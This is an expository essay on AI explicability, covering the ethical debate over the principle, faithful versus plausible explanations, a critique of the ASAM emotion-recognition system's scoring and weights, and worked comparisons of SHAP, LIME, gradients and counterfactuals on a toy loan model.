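# Explicability in practice: from a model's internal workings to the explanations its users see

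## What explicability asks for, and the steps from a model to an explanation

Explicability is the principle that people should be able to understand how an artificial intelligence (AI) system reaches its results and to find out who answers for them. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed it in 2018 after comparing six sets of ethical principles for AI, 47 principles in all. Most of these fitted under four headings that medical ethicists already used: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. One demand that did not fit appeared in all six sets, under names such as transparency, accountability or intelligibility. It was that people should be able to understand AI systems and hold someone to account for them. Floridi and colleagues made this a fifth principle with two halves, and Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, gives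 each half as a question: "How does it work?" for intelligibility and "Who is responsible for the way it works?" for accountability.

An organization can meet one half without the other. A bank might publish the whole formula behind its credit score but name nobody a refused applicant can complain to. A hospital might name the responsible doctor, even though that doctor doesn't know why the software flagged the patient.

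An expert group set up by the European Commission adopted the principle of explicability in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. *Explaining the black box* (2020), a paper on AI and the law, reproduces the passage. The group wanted processes to be transparent, a system's capabilities and purpose to be openly communicated, and decisions to be explainable "to the extent possible" to the people affected. It gave users' trust as one reason and added another: "Without such information, a decision cannot be duly contested." The guidelines were not binding, and statutory rights to an explanation are a separate matter. The phrase "to the extent possible" also leaves open how much explanation is enough when the model is very complex.

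### The dispute over the principle

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects that this misplaces the duty to explain, which should depend on the harm a decision can do, whoever or whatever makes it. A parent wants an explanation when a daughter hits her brother but doesn't need one when she suddenly starts dancing, and nobody concludes that children in general must be explicable. Robbins adds that a blanket requirement would keep useful tools out of service, such as software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software is 93% accurate, against 73% for human operators, and on average 30 seconds faster. Robbins would judge it on that record alone. It is slightly less harmless than it looks, however, because operators may come to assume that no alert means no cardiac arrest, a worry Robbins reports in a footnote.

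Robbins's other argument is more ambitious. It holds that explicable AI would be redundant. Suppose a lender's model explains each refusal. The explanation helps only if someone can tell good reasons, such as a high debt ratio, from bad ones, such as the applicant's height. But a lender who already knows which reasons are acceptable can write them into an ordinary program, and so doesn't need machine learning, in which a model learns its own rules from examples.

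This argument seems too strong, because knowing which considerations are acceptable is not the same as knowing how to weigh them, and machine learning supplies the weighing. In a much-discussed medical case, a model trained on the records of pneumonia patients rated people with asthma as less likely to die. Those patients had died less often because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. Any doctor's list of acceptable considerations would include asthma, so checking the model against that list would not have caught the error. The model had the direction of asthma's effect wrong, and a doctor who saw this could recognise the mistake at once without being able to write out the correct formula for the risk of death.

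Cheon largely accommodates the rest of Robbins's case by treating explicability as a *prima facie* duty, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it, and by limiting it to morally significant uses such as sentencing, policing and hiring. More accurate diagnosis, urgency or an applicant's privacy could override the duty. The limit excludes the game-playing programs and spam filters. But Robbins argues that once someone has listed the decisions that need explaining, the principle "will no longer have anything to do with artificial intelligence".

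Defenders of the principle in medical ethics have addressed a version of that point. The objection is that doctors often cannot say how they reached a diagnosis either, so software should not have to meet a stricter standard. Defenders reply that other people can inspect a doctor's training, professional norms and the habits of the ward. These can explain a decision even when the doctor cannot, and a model has no reliable link to anything similar. The reply is only partly convincing, because norms explain doctors' decisions in general better than they explain one doctor's choice in a single case. Still, it gives a reason for a principle about AI in particular.

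Other critics accept the duty but deny that it is a principle, since it only serves the four older ones. Defenders agree that explicability serves the others, but they place it midway between moral theory and practical rules. People with quite different moral theories can agree that nobody should use a tool on patients when they know they cannot understand the tool. This last disagreement makes little practical difference, because both sides want the explanations.

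### Weights, activations and two ways to explain a model

A model is a calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Those numbers are its *weights*, and training consists of adjusting them until the outputs match a set of examples well enough. An invented loan model can be as small as this:

score = 50 + 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt ratio

Income is in thousands of euros a year, and the debt ratio is the percentage of income that goes on repayments. The lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt ratio of 45 scores 50 + 20 − 36 = 34, so the lender refuses the application.

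A neural network stacks a great many such sums in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by the layer's weights *W*, adds constants *b*, and applies a simple fixed function *f* (one common choice turns every negative number into zero):

*a* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)

The resulting list *a* is the layer's *activation*, and it becomes the input to the next layer. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations are computed anew for each input. The weights and activations together make up the *model internals*, everything between input and output. Large language models, which chatbots are built on, have billions of weights or more, and each layer produces an activation thousands of numbers long for every word or piece of a word.

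An engineer with access to the model can print out every one of these numbers, but they have no labels. In the loan formula, −0.8 applies to debt, whereas a single number inside a large network seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Cheon distinguishes this opacity from a company's secrecy and from a reader's lack of technical training, which both have more obvious remedies.

An explanation can be *global*, describing the model as a whole, or *local*, describing a single decision or a small group of them. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) point out that a formula like the one above provides both. The weights 0.5 and −0.8 are the global explanation. The local explanation comes from putting in the applicant's figures, which shows that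 income added 20 points and debt took off 36.

A model of that kind is *self-interpretable*, meaning that a person can read the model itself. Decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, are also self-interpretable. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* gives the example of a credit-scoring tree in which a lender can trace each step from income and employment history to the decision. For models too complex to trace, developers add a *post-hoc* explanation, which uses separate software to describe or approximate the model after the fact, often only by sending the model inputs and observing the outputs.

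Researchers disagree about whether a readable model has to be less accurate. Phillips and colleagues report both positions, including that of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that in many cases a model can be readable without losing accuracy, and that high-stakes decisions should therefore use readable models by default. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to check. Researchers had treated attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each word draws on the others, as inherently interpretable until later experiments cast doubt on whether attention patterns show what drives the output.

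### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

That doubt concerns *faithfulness*, which is how well an explanation matches what produced the output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on keeping the two separate and invent a system to show why.

The system classifies texts and explains each answer with a heat map, which colours the words that supposedly mattered most. In fact, the software highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the odd ones, so they make better decisions with the maps than without. Yet every map is false as an account of how the classifier works, so neither users' approval nor their improved performance is evidence of faithfulness. The paper's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction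 that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

Testing for faithfulness is awkward because nobody has the true explanation to compare against. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rest on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently therefore fails.
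- A model treats similar inputs alike if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. A method fails if its explanation changes when a trivial change to the input leaves the output as it was.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. A tester can then delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes.

All three are questionable. Two people can reach the same verdict for different reasons, and presumably two models can too. The words in a sentence do not act independently. The tests are also much better at refuting a method than at confirming one, since one counterexample refutes it, but confirming it would require checking an enormous number of inputs. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find a case where it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore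 want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than ask whether it is faithful. Those measurements are more useful to anyone deciding whether to show users an explanation.

### The five steps

Getting from a model to an explanation that someone can use takes five steps. The table follows the refused loan applicant through them.

| Step | What enters | What leaves | The loan applicant |
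|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | The model, or just its answers to test inputs, and the case at hand | A *read-out*: raw findings about the model or the decision | Income +20, debt −36 |
| Put into words or pictures | The read-out | A sentence, chart or heat map | "Your repayments take up too much of your income" |
| Display | The sentence or picture, and a choice of who sees it and when | What a person actually sees | A letter to the applicant, a screen for the loan officer |
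| Record | Inputs, model version, output, explanation, and what staff did | A *decision record* | A file with the score of 34 and the officer's name |
| Answer challenges | The applicant's objection and the decision record | A decision that a reviewer has confirmed or changed, with reasons | The applicant had already paid off one loan; the ratio falls to 15, the score rises to 58, and the lender approves |

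The first three steps serve intelligibility and the last two mainly serve accountability. The order is looser than a table suggests. For example, a lender has to store the inputs and the model version when the model runs, whether or not anyone later asks for an explanation.

Each step can lose or distort information that later steps cannot restore. The sentence in the applicant's letter is faithful but incomplete, because it omits the pass mark and the points for income. That omission hardly matters when there are only two inputs. A read-out from a language model may contain hundreds of entries, so a person or a program has to choose which few to mention, and readers cannot tell from a fluent sentence what was left out. If a second language model writes the sentence, it may also add things that were not in the read-out.

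### Who the explanation is for

How much loss is acceptable depends on the reader. Robbins holds that the explanation is for the person using the system. A heat map over a brain scan is meaningful to the physician responsible for the diagnosis but means almost nothing to the patient. Likewise, an applicant who learns that they were refused because of a high debt ratio cannot tell whether the ratio was high enough to justify the refusal.

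Cheon thinks this is right only about the user. Professional users need explanations so that they can make an informed decision to accept or overrule a recommendation. The people they decide about need explanations for warranted trust, which means having good reason to rely on the whole arrangement of software, staff and rules. An applicant who needs background knowledge to judge a reason may still need the reason. Cheon's argument is stronger, and Robbins partly concedes it, again in a footnote, by allowing that affected people should sometimes get an explanation so that they can contest a mistake or learn what to change.

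Four kinds of recipient matter in practice, and they need different things:

- *Developers* want to find faults. They can use long, technical read-outs and would rather have too much detail than too little.
- *Auditors* and regulators check a system against stated requirements, so they need global explanations, test results and records they can verify for themselves.
- *Professional users*, such as doctors and loan officers, need a local explanation short enough to read before they act. Asghari, Birner and colleagues (2022) add that such experts also need to know a system's potential, risks and limits, and that explaining should begin before the system goes into use.
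- *Affected persons* need the grounds of their own decision in plain language and a way to challenge it. Asghari and colleagues want a larger role for the advocates who support them, whose interest lies more in the model and its limits as a whole than in any one result.

The report by Phillips and colleagues sets out four principles for systems that are meant to be explainable. *Explanation* requires the system to give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, regardless of how good they are. *Meaningful* requires that the intended recipients understand them. *Explanation accuracy*, or faithfulness, requires that they correctly reflect how the system produced the output, whether or not the output was right. *Knowledge limits* requires the system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough. For example, a bird classifier given a picture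 of an apple should report that it found no bird. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that meaningfulness and accuracy can conflict, because a full account may be useless to a layperson and a simple one may be incomplete. The principles are also narrower than explicability. Phillips and colleagues exclude the use of a system after its release, and none of the principles concerns who is responsible for a decision, so a lender could satisfy all four without giving a refused applicant anyone to contact.

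## A complete example: an emotion-recognition system that displays its workings

*Toward Accountable and Explainable Artificial Intelligence Part Two* (Vice and Khan, 2022) describes a working system that is much harder to read than the refused applicant's invented loan formula. The Affective State Assessment Module (ASAM) attaches to a robot and takes in a person's face and speech through a camera and a microphone. It estimates in real time whether the person is happy, sad, angry, afraid, disgusted, surprised or neutral. ("Affective state" means a mood or emotion.) Vice and Khan, engineers at Curtin University in Australia, built the module to demonstrate a framework they call Accountable eXplainable AI (AXAI), so it also shows its user how it arrived at the estimate.

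### The three axes of the framework

Khan and Vice (2022) present the theory in *Toward Accountable and Explainable Artificial Intelligence Part one*. They object that developers usually rate explainable systems only on explainability and accuracy, so Accountable, Explainable Artificial Intelligence (AXAI) adds accountability as a third axis. Each axis has three components. Vice (2022) gives rules for scoring each component from 0 to 5 in a doctoral thesis on the same work, *Accountable, Explainable Artificial Intelligence Incorporation Framework*.

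| Axis | Components | Who sets the score |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Time a person needs to inspect the information, to recognise what an output means, and to put a familiar name to an output that the system labels in its own terms | Outside assessors |
| Predictive accuracy | Ratio of test data to training data, amount of training data, rate of wrong labels | Developers |
| Accountability | How well a person can inspect the inputs, the processed data in between, and the outputs | Outside assessors |

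Dividing each score by 5 gives three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, between 0 and 1. The score for the whole axis is the length of the vector they form, √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²), which is at most √3 (about 1.732).

The word "time" is a little misleading, because assessors don't measure time but give a mark for how quick and easy the information seems. The definition of accountability matters more. Khan and Vice want inspectable data so that people can establish a chain of responsibility when a system fails. Such data would help an investigator, but, as with the NIST principles, none of the three components covers who has to answer for a mistake.

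### From camera and microphone to one number

The camera image goes to a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over a picture to detect edges, then shapes, then larger features. Vice and Khan adapted an existing network, InceptionV3, and trained it on a standard collection of facial expressions. The software first places a face in one of three broad groups and then picks an emotion within that group. Vice and Khan split the task this way partly because a few small choices are easier to explain than one choice among seven.

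The software analyses sound in two ways. To assess *how* something is said, it computes 24 numbers that describe features such as the voice's power, stress and mix of frequencies. Support-vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates labelled examples, then classify each list of numbers by emotion, again in two stages.

The software analyses *what* is said by transcribing the speech and looking up the words in a lexicon from Canada's National Research Council, which rates English words for pleasantness, arousal and sense of control. It averages the ratings of the words it finds, measures the distance *d* from that average to the ratings of each emotion, and computes 1/(1 + *d*), so that a perfect match scores 1. This method can be crude. In Vice and Khan's screenshot, the test sentence was "this is a test purely for the purposes of paper", and the software based its estimate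 of the speaker's emotion on "test", "purely" and "paper".

A weighted sum then combines the three channels for each emotion:

final score = 0.55 × face + 0.38 × voice + 0.07 × words

Suppose the face, voice and word channels score happiness at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. Once weighted, these scores become 0.33, 0.114 and 0.035, which add up to 0.479. The software does the same for the other emotions and chooses the label with the highest total.

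### What the user sees

ASAM has five windows. The first opens when the program starts and shows the live inputs, including the video and the transcript with the matched words highlighted. A second window beside it shows the combined result. Buttons open separate windows for the face, the voice and the words, each in its own colour, so that a user interested in only one channel can ignore the rest. Vice and Khan count 56 different outputs, which fits seven emotional states multiplied by two measures and four results windows.

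The two measures are *confidence* and *dominance*. Confidence is how strongly a classifier favours an emotion at that moment, and table cells shade from white to green as it rises. Dominance is how much of a period an emotion accounts for:

dominance = (predictions of that emotion ÷ all predictions in the period) × 100%

If the software makes 50 predictions and 30 of them are "happy", happiness has a dominance of 60%. Vice and Khan suggest that high percentages for several emotions at once would alert the user to inconsistent input. That seems right, but the percentages would not reveal a consistent error. If the face network mistakes someone's resting expression for anger, anger will dominate the display for as long as the person sits still. Neither measure shows how often the module is correct.

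### Designing the screen with users

Vice and Khan used extreme programming, a method in which developers release a partly finished program, collect users' reactions and revise it in short rounds. They count 24 blocks of work at 48 person-hours each, or 1,152 person-hours in all. They used a shared table to record what users wanted from a feature, whether users found it good, complicated or in need of revision, and whether they then used or rejected it.

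The finished screen reflects choices made in these rounds. It labels emotions by name, where the underlying program uses only the numbers 0 to 6, and shows the channels in separate windows. Users also asked for more information about how the module processed each signal. However, Vice and Khan note that users in this scheme must know the system's requirements and the field it will serve. That describes a professional operator, but hardly the person in front of the camera, whose emotions the module classifies.

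### What the scores measure

Vice and Khan report a predictive accuracy of 1.546. This is the length of a vector with components 1.0, 0.811 and 0.8559:

√(1.0² + 0.811² + 0.8559²) = √2.390 = 1.546

Khan and Vice define predictive accuracy by the same three ingredients, and Vice's thesis supplies the working:

- *Training data.* There were about 100 face samples and 200 voice samples per emotion. These earn 4 and 4.11 out of 5, an average of 4.055, which becomes 0.811.
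- *Wrong labels.* The face and voice classifiers had error rates of 22.71% and 18.9%, an average of 20.8%. This earns 4.28, which becomes 0.8559.
- *Data split.* Vice used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, and awards this the full 5, which becomes 1.0.

The arithmetic is correct, and the marks for data and errors follow from the scoring bands in the thesis, but the mark for the split does not. The 80:20 split received a 5, which the bands reserve for ratios above 4.5. Its ratio is 4, which earns a 3 and lowers the score to 1.32. (If the ratio is test data over training data, it is 0.25 and earns nothing.) An older Curtin system that Vice scored for comparison also received a 5, for an even 1:1 split, so the published scores evidently don't use the printed bands.

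Even if the bands were corrected, strong components could still make up for a missing one, which is a bigger problem. A classifier with ample training data and an approved split could label every face wrongly and still score √2, or 1.414, for predictive accuracy, which is higher than the older system's 1.342. For accountability, a complete black box with perfectly clear inputs and outputs would likewise score 1.414, while ASAM, which shows some of what happens in between, scored 1.139.

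Ten volunteers with backgrounds in engineering, science and psychology scored ASAM's accountability. They received a short briefing and a manual and used the system for about twenty minutes. On average they gave the outputs 3.8 out of 5 and the inputs 3.55, but the processed data only 1.9. The separate scores are more informative than the total because they show that the weakness is in the middle of the process, which is the hardest part to explain.

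Vice then built a successor, the State Assessment Module (SAM), and eight assessors rated its processed data 3.5. That looks like an improvement, though both groups were small and the ratings record impressions. Vice's account of these surveys includes no test of whether the windows helped anyone catch a wrong label or make a better decision. Vice and Khan's paper on the implementation describes collaboration with users throughout, but does not report how many took part or measure what they understood.

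### Where the weights come from

Anyone using ASAM can see the weights 0.55, 0.38 and 0.07. Vice and Khan fixed them by hand and support them with a single citation, to the psychologist Albert Mehrabian.

Mehrabian's percentages come from two small experiments published in 1967. In one, listeners heard single words in different tones of voice. In the other, listeners heard the word "maybe" in different tones while looking at photographs of different facial expressions. The listeners judged how much the speaker liked the person addressed. When the cues conflicted, tone counted for more than the word, and the face counted for more than tone. Mehrabian combined the two results into the rule of 7% words, 38% voice and 55% face, and has since warned that it applies only when people are talking about their feelings or attitudes.

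ASAM applies the rule to seven emotions in running speech on any subject, whereas Mehrabian's listeners judged only liking. It also uses Mehrabian's percentages, which estimate how much human listeners relied on each cue, as weights for combining its classifiers. Those weights should depend on how reliable each classifier is. The voice classifier gets much less weight than the face classifier, although by Vice's figures it made slightly fewer errors. Vice and Khan describe the 55% as covering "facial expressions and body language", but the module does not measure body language.

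The weight for words has the least support. Vice and Khan tested the face and voice classifiers on the RAVDESS recordings, but the sentences in them are not emotionally charged, so they could not test the word channel. Vice later left that channel out of SAM because it had not been properly tested. The channel has little effect anyway. If the lexicon's ratings run from 0 to 1, the distance *d* cannot exceed √3, so every word score lies between 0.37 and 1. After multiplication by 0.07, the word scores can move one emotion at most 0.044 ahead of another. The system will almost certainly classify someone who says "I am terrified" with a calm face and a level voice as neutral.

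Developers could have chosen the weights by trying several sets on labelled recordings and keeping the one with the fewest errors, but Vice and Khan report no such comparison. To their credit, they published the weights and the citation, which made this criticism possible. But displaying a rule does not justify it, and a user who sees "0.55" on a screen may well assume that someone has tested it.

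### The part that stays opaque

The weighted sum is only the last step. In the worked example, the face supplies 0.33 of the 0.479 total, more than two-thirds, and that contribution comes from a network with over 20 million weights. The face window shows how strongly the network favours each emotion, but not whether the mouth, the eyebrows or the lighting was responsible. The voice channel is somewhat easier to interpret because its 24 inputs have known meanings, but few people could picture a boundary in 24 dimensions. Users can see outputs at three points instead of one, which falls short of Vice and Khan's claim that information at each stage "would eliminate the black box".

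Khan went further in public. In *Curtin pioneers a way to see inside the ‘brain’ of AI*, published by Startup News, a site that Curtin sponsors, Khan imagines a rescue robot that helps one accident victim and leaves others unattended. Khan says people would demand the robot's moral reasons, and adds, "Our system solves that problem." But ASAM's windows contain percentages for seven emotional states, and nothing in them resembles a moral reason.

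SAM, the successor, does offer reasons in words, but these raise the problem of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg describe. Vice wrote a sentence in advance for each label. When SAM classifies a voice as very sad, its explanation includes the words "as I sense they are quiet, with their voice sounding slurred and resonant". Vice based the wording on published research about how sad people tend to sound, so the explanation is plausible by design. It is only sometimes faithful, because the label selects the sentence, whatever features of the voice led to the classification. If SAM labelled a loud speaker as very sad, the explanation would still call the speaker quiet.

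### Emotion recognition under the EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as faces and voices, which together carry 93% of the weight in ASAM's formula. An employer in the EU therefore could not use the module to monitor staff mood, however well it displayed its workings. Elsewhere, the Act lists emotion recognition among its high-risk uses and requires whoever deploys it to inform the people exposed to it.

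The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for the ban. Employers and schools have power over the people they would be monitoring, and the science is doubtful because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The second reason also limits what can be concluded from ASAM's average error of 20.8%. The RAVDESS recordings show actors performing assigned emotions, and Vice and Khan tested the face classifiers on about thirteen minutes of speech. The software usually recognised the emotion an actor was trying to portray, which is weak evidence that it can recognise what an employee or a pupil feels.

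### From one system to a whole organisation

The organisation must decide whether to use such a system at all, and screen design cannot settle that question. *Beyond the black box* (Solaimani and Long, 2025) addresses this organisational level for banks and insurers. It proposes a maturity model with three dimensions: transparency, interpretability and accountability. The model describes stages of practice so that a firm can judge where it stands and what to do next. Unlike AXAI, it includes responsibility for a system under accountability.

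Solaimani and Long argue that existing guidance tends to cover one aspect of explicability or stop at definitions, and that firms need to build the principle into their routine work. From interviews with experts, they conclude that a firm should treat explicability as a whole, introduce it step by step and apply it consistently. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out whether a framework makes sense to practitioners, but establishing that firms at a higher stage treat their customers more fairly would require comparing outcomes.

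The paper's main concern is fair treatment, in particular unintended discrimination. Solaimani and Long note that a model can reconstruct a forbidden attribute such as race from other data that correlates with it. They also warn of lock-in, where a technology becomes hard to change once a firm depends on it. This is a reason to start before a model is in wide use. In one of their examples, Latino and African American borrowers in the United States paid 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) more in mortgage interest. A loan officer with an AXAI-style display could inspect every input and weight for one of these borrowers and find no mention of race. Someone has to compare the rates of many borrowers to see the gap, so the lender has to assign that task.

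## Explaining a score by its inputs: attributions and counterfactuals

In a weighted sum like ASAM's, each channel's contribution to the total is easy to see. Contributions are harder to separate when inputs interact, as they do in most models that learn their rules from data. *Feature attribution* methods still try to estimate how much each input raised or lowered the output. *Counterfactual explanations* instead state what change in the input would have changed the output.

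The methods are easiest to compare on a case small enough to check by hand. Suppose a lender's model starts every applicant at 50 points, adds 20 for a steady job and 10 for low debt, and adds another 15 for having both. The lender approves anyone with at least 65, so there are four possible results:

| | High debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| No steady job | 50, refusal | 60, refusal |
| Steady job | 70, approval | 95, approval |

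An applicant with neither scores 45 points less than an applicant with both. The formula doesn't determine how much of that gap comes from the job and how much from the debt, because the 15 points for the combination depend on both.

### Dividing the gap: Shapley values

In game theory, the *Shapley value* is a way to divide money that several people earned together. Each person's share is the amount they add on joining the group, averaged over every order in which the group could have formed. Several researchers had already applied this rule to model inputs when Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the version now in wide use. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced it, also showed that six existing methods were variants of one form.

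For the refused applicant, start from a reference applicant who has both a job and low debt, and change one thing at a time:

- *Job first.* Losing the job takes the score from 95 to 60 (−35), and higher debt then takes it to 50 (−10).
- *Debt first.* Higher debt takes the score from 95 to 70 (−25), and losing the job then takes it to 50 (−20).

The job's average effect is (−35 − 20)/2 = −27.5, and the debt's is (−10 − 25)/2 = −17.5. Together they make up the whole gap of −45. For a model with *M* inputs, the attribution of input *i* is

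φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is a set of inputs other than *i* that have already switched to the applicant's values, |*S*| is how many there are, and *v*(*S*) is the model's score at that point. The sum runs over every possible *S*. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs in total, it is always 1/2.

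Lundberg and Lee prove that, within their class of methods, only these values combine three properties: the shares add up to the full difference, an absent input gets nothing, and an input whose contribution grows never gets a smaller share. Calculating the values exactly takes a lot of computation because the number of sets doubles with each extra input and passes a million at 20, so practical versions estimate them. Kernel SHAP only sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs. Deep SHAP is faster, but it needs the model's internals because it works backwards through the layers of a neural network. In practice, the reference is usually the average over a background sample, not one person.

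Attributions depend on the choice of reference. If the same applicant is compared with someone who has a steady job and high debt, and who scores 70, the gap is 20 points and the job accounts for all of it. Debt gets zero because both people have high debt, although the applicant would still gain 10 points by reducing it. Neither set of attributions is wrong, because each divides a different gap.

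The first set of attributions could also mislead the applicant about how to get approved. The applicant is 15 points short, and paying down debt would add only 10, bringing the score to 60. Debt's attribution is −17.5 because it includes half of the bonus for having both low debt and a job, which an applicant without a job can't get. If a lender put that figure in a refusal letter, the applicant could pay down the debt expecting a score of 67.5 and be refused again.

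### Fitting a simple formula nearby: LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, builds a small readable model of the area around one case. The software makes altered copies of the applicant, asks the model to score them, and fits a weighted sum to the results. It needs no access to the internals. Formally, it looks for the simple formula *g* that minimises

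*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

*L* adds up the squared differences between the model *f* and the formula *g*, with more weight (π) on copies close to the original. Ω is a penalty for complicated formulas.

The attributions depend heavily on the weighting π. Suppose the refused applicant counts fully, people who differ in one respect count half, and the person who differs in both counts a quarter. Without the penalty, the best-fitting sum gives a steady job 25 points and low debt 15. If all four people count equally, the figures become 27.5 and 17.5, the same sizes as the SHAP values. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the figures approach 20 and 10. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's users choose these settings by rule of thumb, whereas one particular weighting, which Kernel SHAP uses, reproduces Shapley values.

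### Following the gradient

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. The software that trains a neural network already computes gradients, so anyone with the full model can get them with little computation. They don't exist for tree-based models, whose outputs move in jumps. If job and low debt in the loan example could take any value between 0 and 1, the gradient for the refused applicant would be 20 for job and 10 for low debt.

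Plain gradients fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for a rise that nothing else could have caused. Their alternative, *integrated gradients*, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x*′ (an all-black picture, for instance) to the actual input *x*:

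IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* dα

When the baseline is the applicant who has both, this gives −27.5 and −17.5, the same as the SHAP values. The two methods can also give different results. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, because it is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

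They also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their type to satisfy certain axioms, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the argument with four sets of axioms, each of which singles out the method within a class. However, a refused applicant may care little about axioms such as linearity or completeness.

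### Searching for the smallest change

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes a search for an altered applicant *x*′ who resembles the real one, *x*, as closely as possible but receives a chosen score *y*′:

min over *x*′, max over λ:  λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and *d* measures how much the inputs have changed. The software raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. In the loan example, the applicant would have scored 70 with a steady job, and the lender would have approved the loan.

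Despite the title, the published procedure uses gradients, so whoever runs the search needs more than the model's answers. The box stays closed for the recipient, who doesn't have to understand the model. (With only four possible applicants, a few queries are enough.)

The distance *d* matters as much as the reference does in SHAP. The paper tries several distances on a network with 941 weights that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each of five students, it looks for input changes that would produce an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search proposed earlier grade averages of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another, because grades span a small range and changing them added little to the distance. The paper's preferred distance divides each change by how much that input typically varies, then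 adds up the results. This favours changing few inputs, and the search no longer changed any student's grade average.

The resulting counterfactuals changed the race of both black students and none of the three white students, which is evidence that the network used race. The white students' results aren't evidence that race was irrelevant to their scores, because a counterfactual shows one way to get a different result and leaves out everything else the result depends on. Similarly, "get a steady job" leaves out the fact that debt also matters to the refused applicant's result. The search also assumes that inputs can change independently, but a new job may well affect someone's debt. Whether counterfactuals help people contest a decision is partly a legal question.

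| Method | Access needed | Question | Result for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Queries (Kernel SHAP) or internals (Deep SHAP) | How does the gap from a reference divide among the inputs? | Job −27.5, debt −17.5; with the other reference, −20 and 0 |
| LIME | Queries | Which weighted sum fits the scores of similar applicants? | Job 25, low debt 15, with the weights above |
| Gradient | Internals | How fast does the score change at this point? | Job 20, low debt 10 |
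| Integrated gradients | Internals | How does the gap divide along a straight line from the baseline? | Job −27.5, debt −17.5 |
| Counterfactual search | Usually gradients | What is the smallest change that brings approval? | A steady job |

The size of debt's effect is therefore 0, 10, 15 or 17.5 points, and all four figures are correct for the same tiny model.

### Deletion and randomisation tests

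Nobody can check the attributions of a real network by hand. An obvious substitute is the deletion test that Jacovi and Goldberg discuss, which removes parts of the input and checks whether the score drops. But as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, the score may drop only because an image with parts missing is unlike anything the network saw in training.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Researchers rank the pixels of each picture by attribution, blank out a share of the highest-ranked ones, train a new network on the altered pictures and measure how far its accuracy falls. They repeat the training five times for each method and share of pixels removed. Some well-known methods did badly. When *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*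 (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels were removed, whether they were ranked by Deep SHAP or integrated gradients.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. If neighbouring pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed, even if the network relied on the first ones removed. The retrained network is also a different model from the one the attributions explained. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing a finished map without using the model or the data often raised its ROAR score, even though such processing cannot add information about the model. The scores consistently favoured blurry maps on three image datasets and in a later variant of the test.

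In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a less demanding requirement, that a heat map explaining a network should at least change when the network is damaged. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. Separately, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised the labels of over 95% of the training images, though they did no better than chance on new ones.

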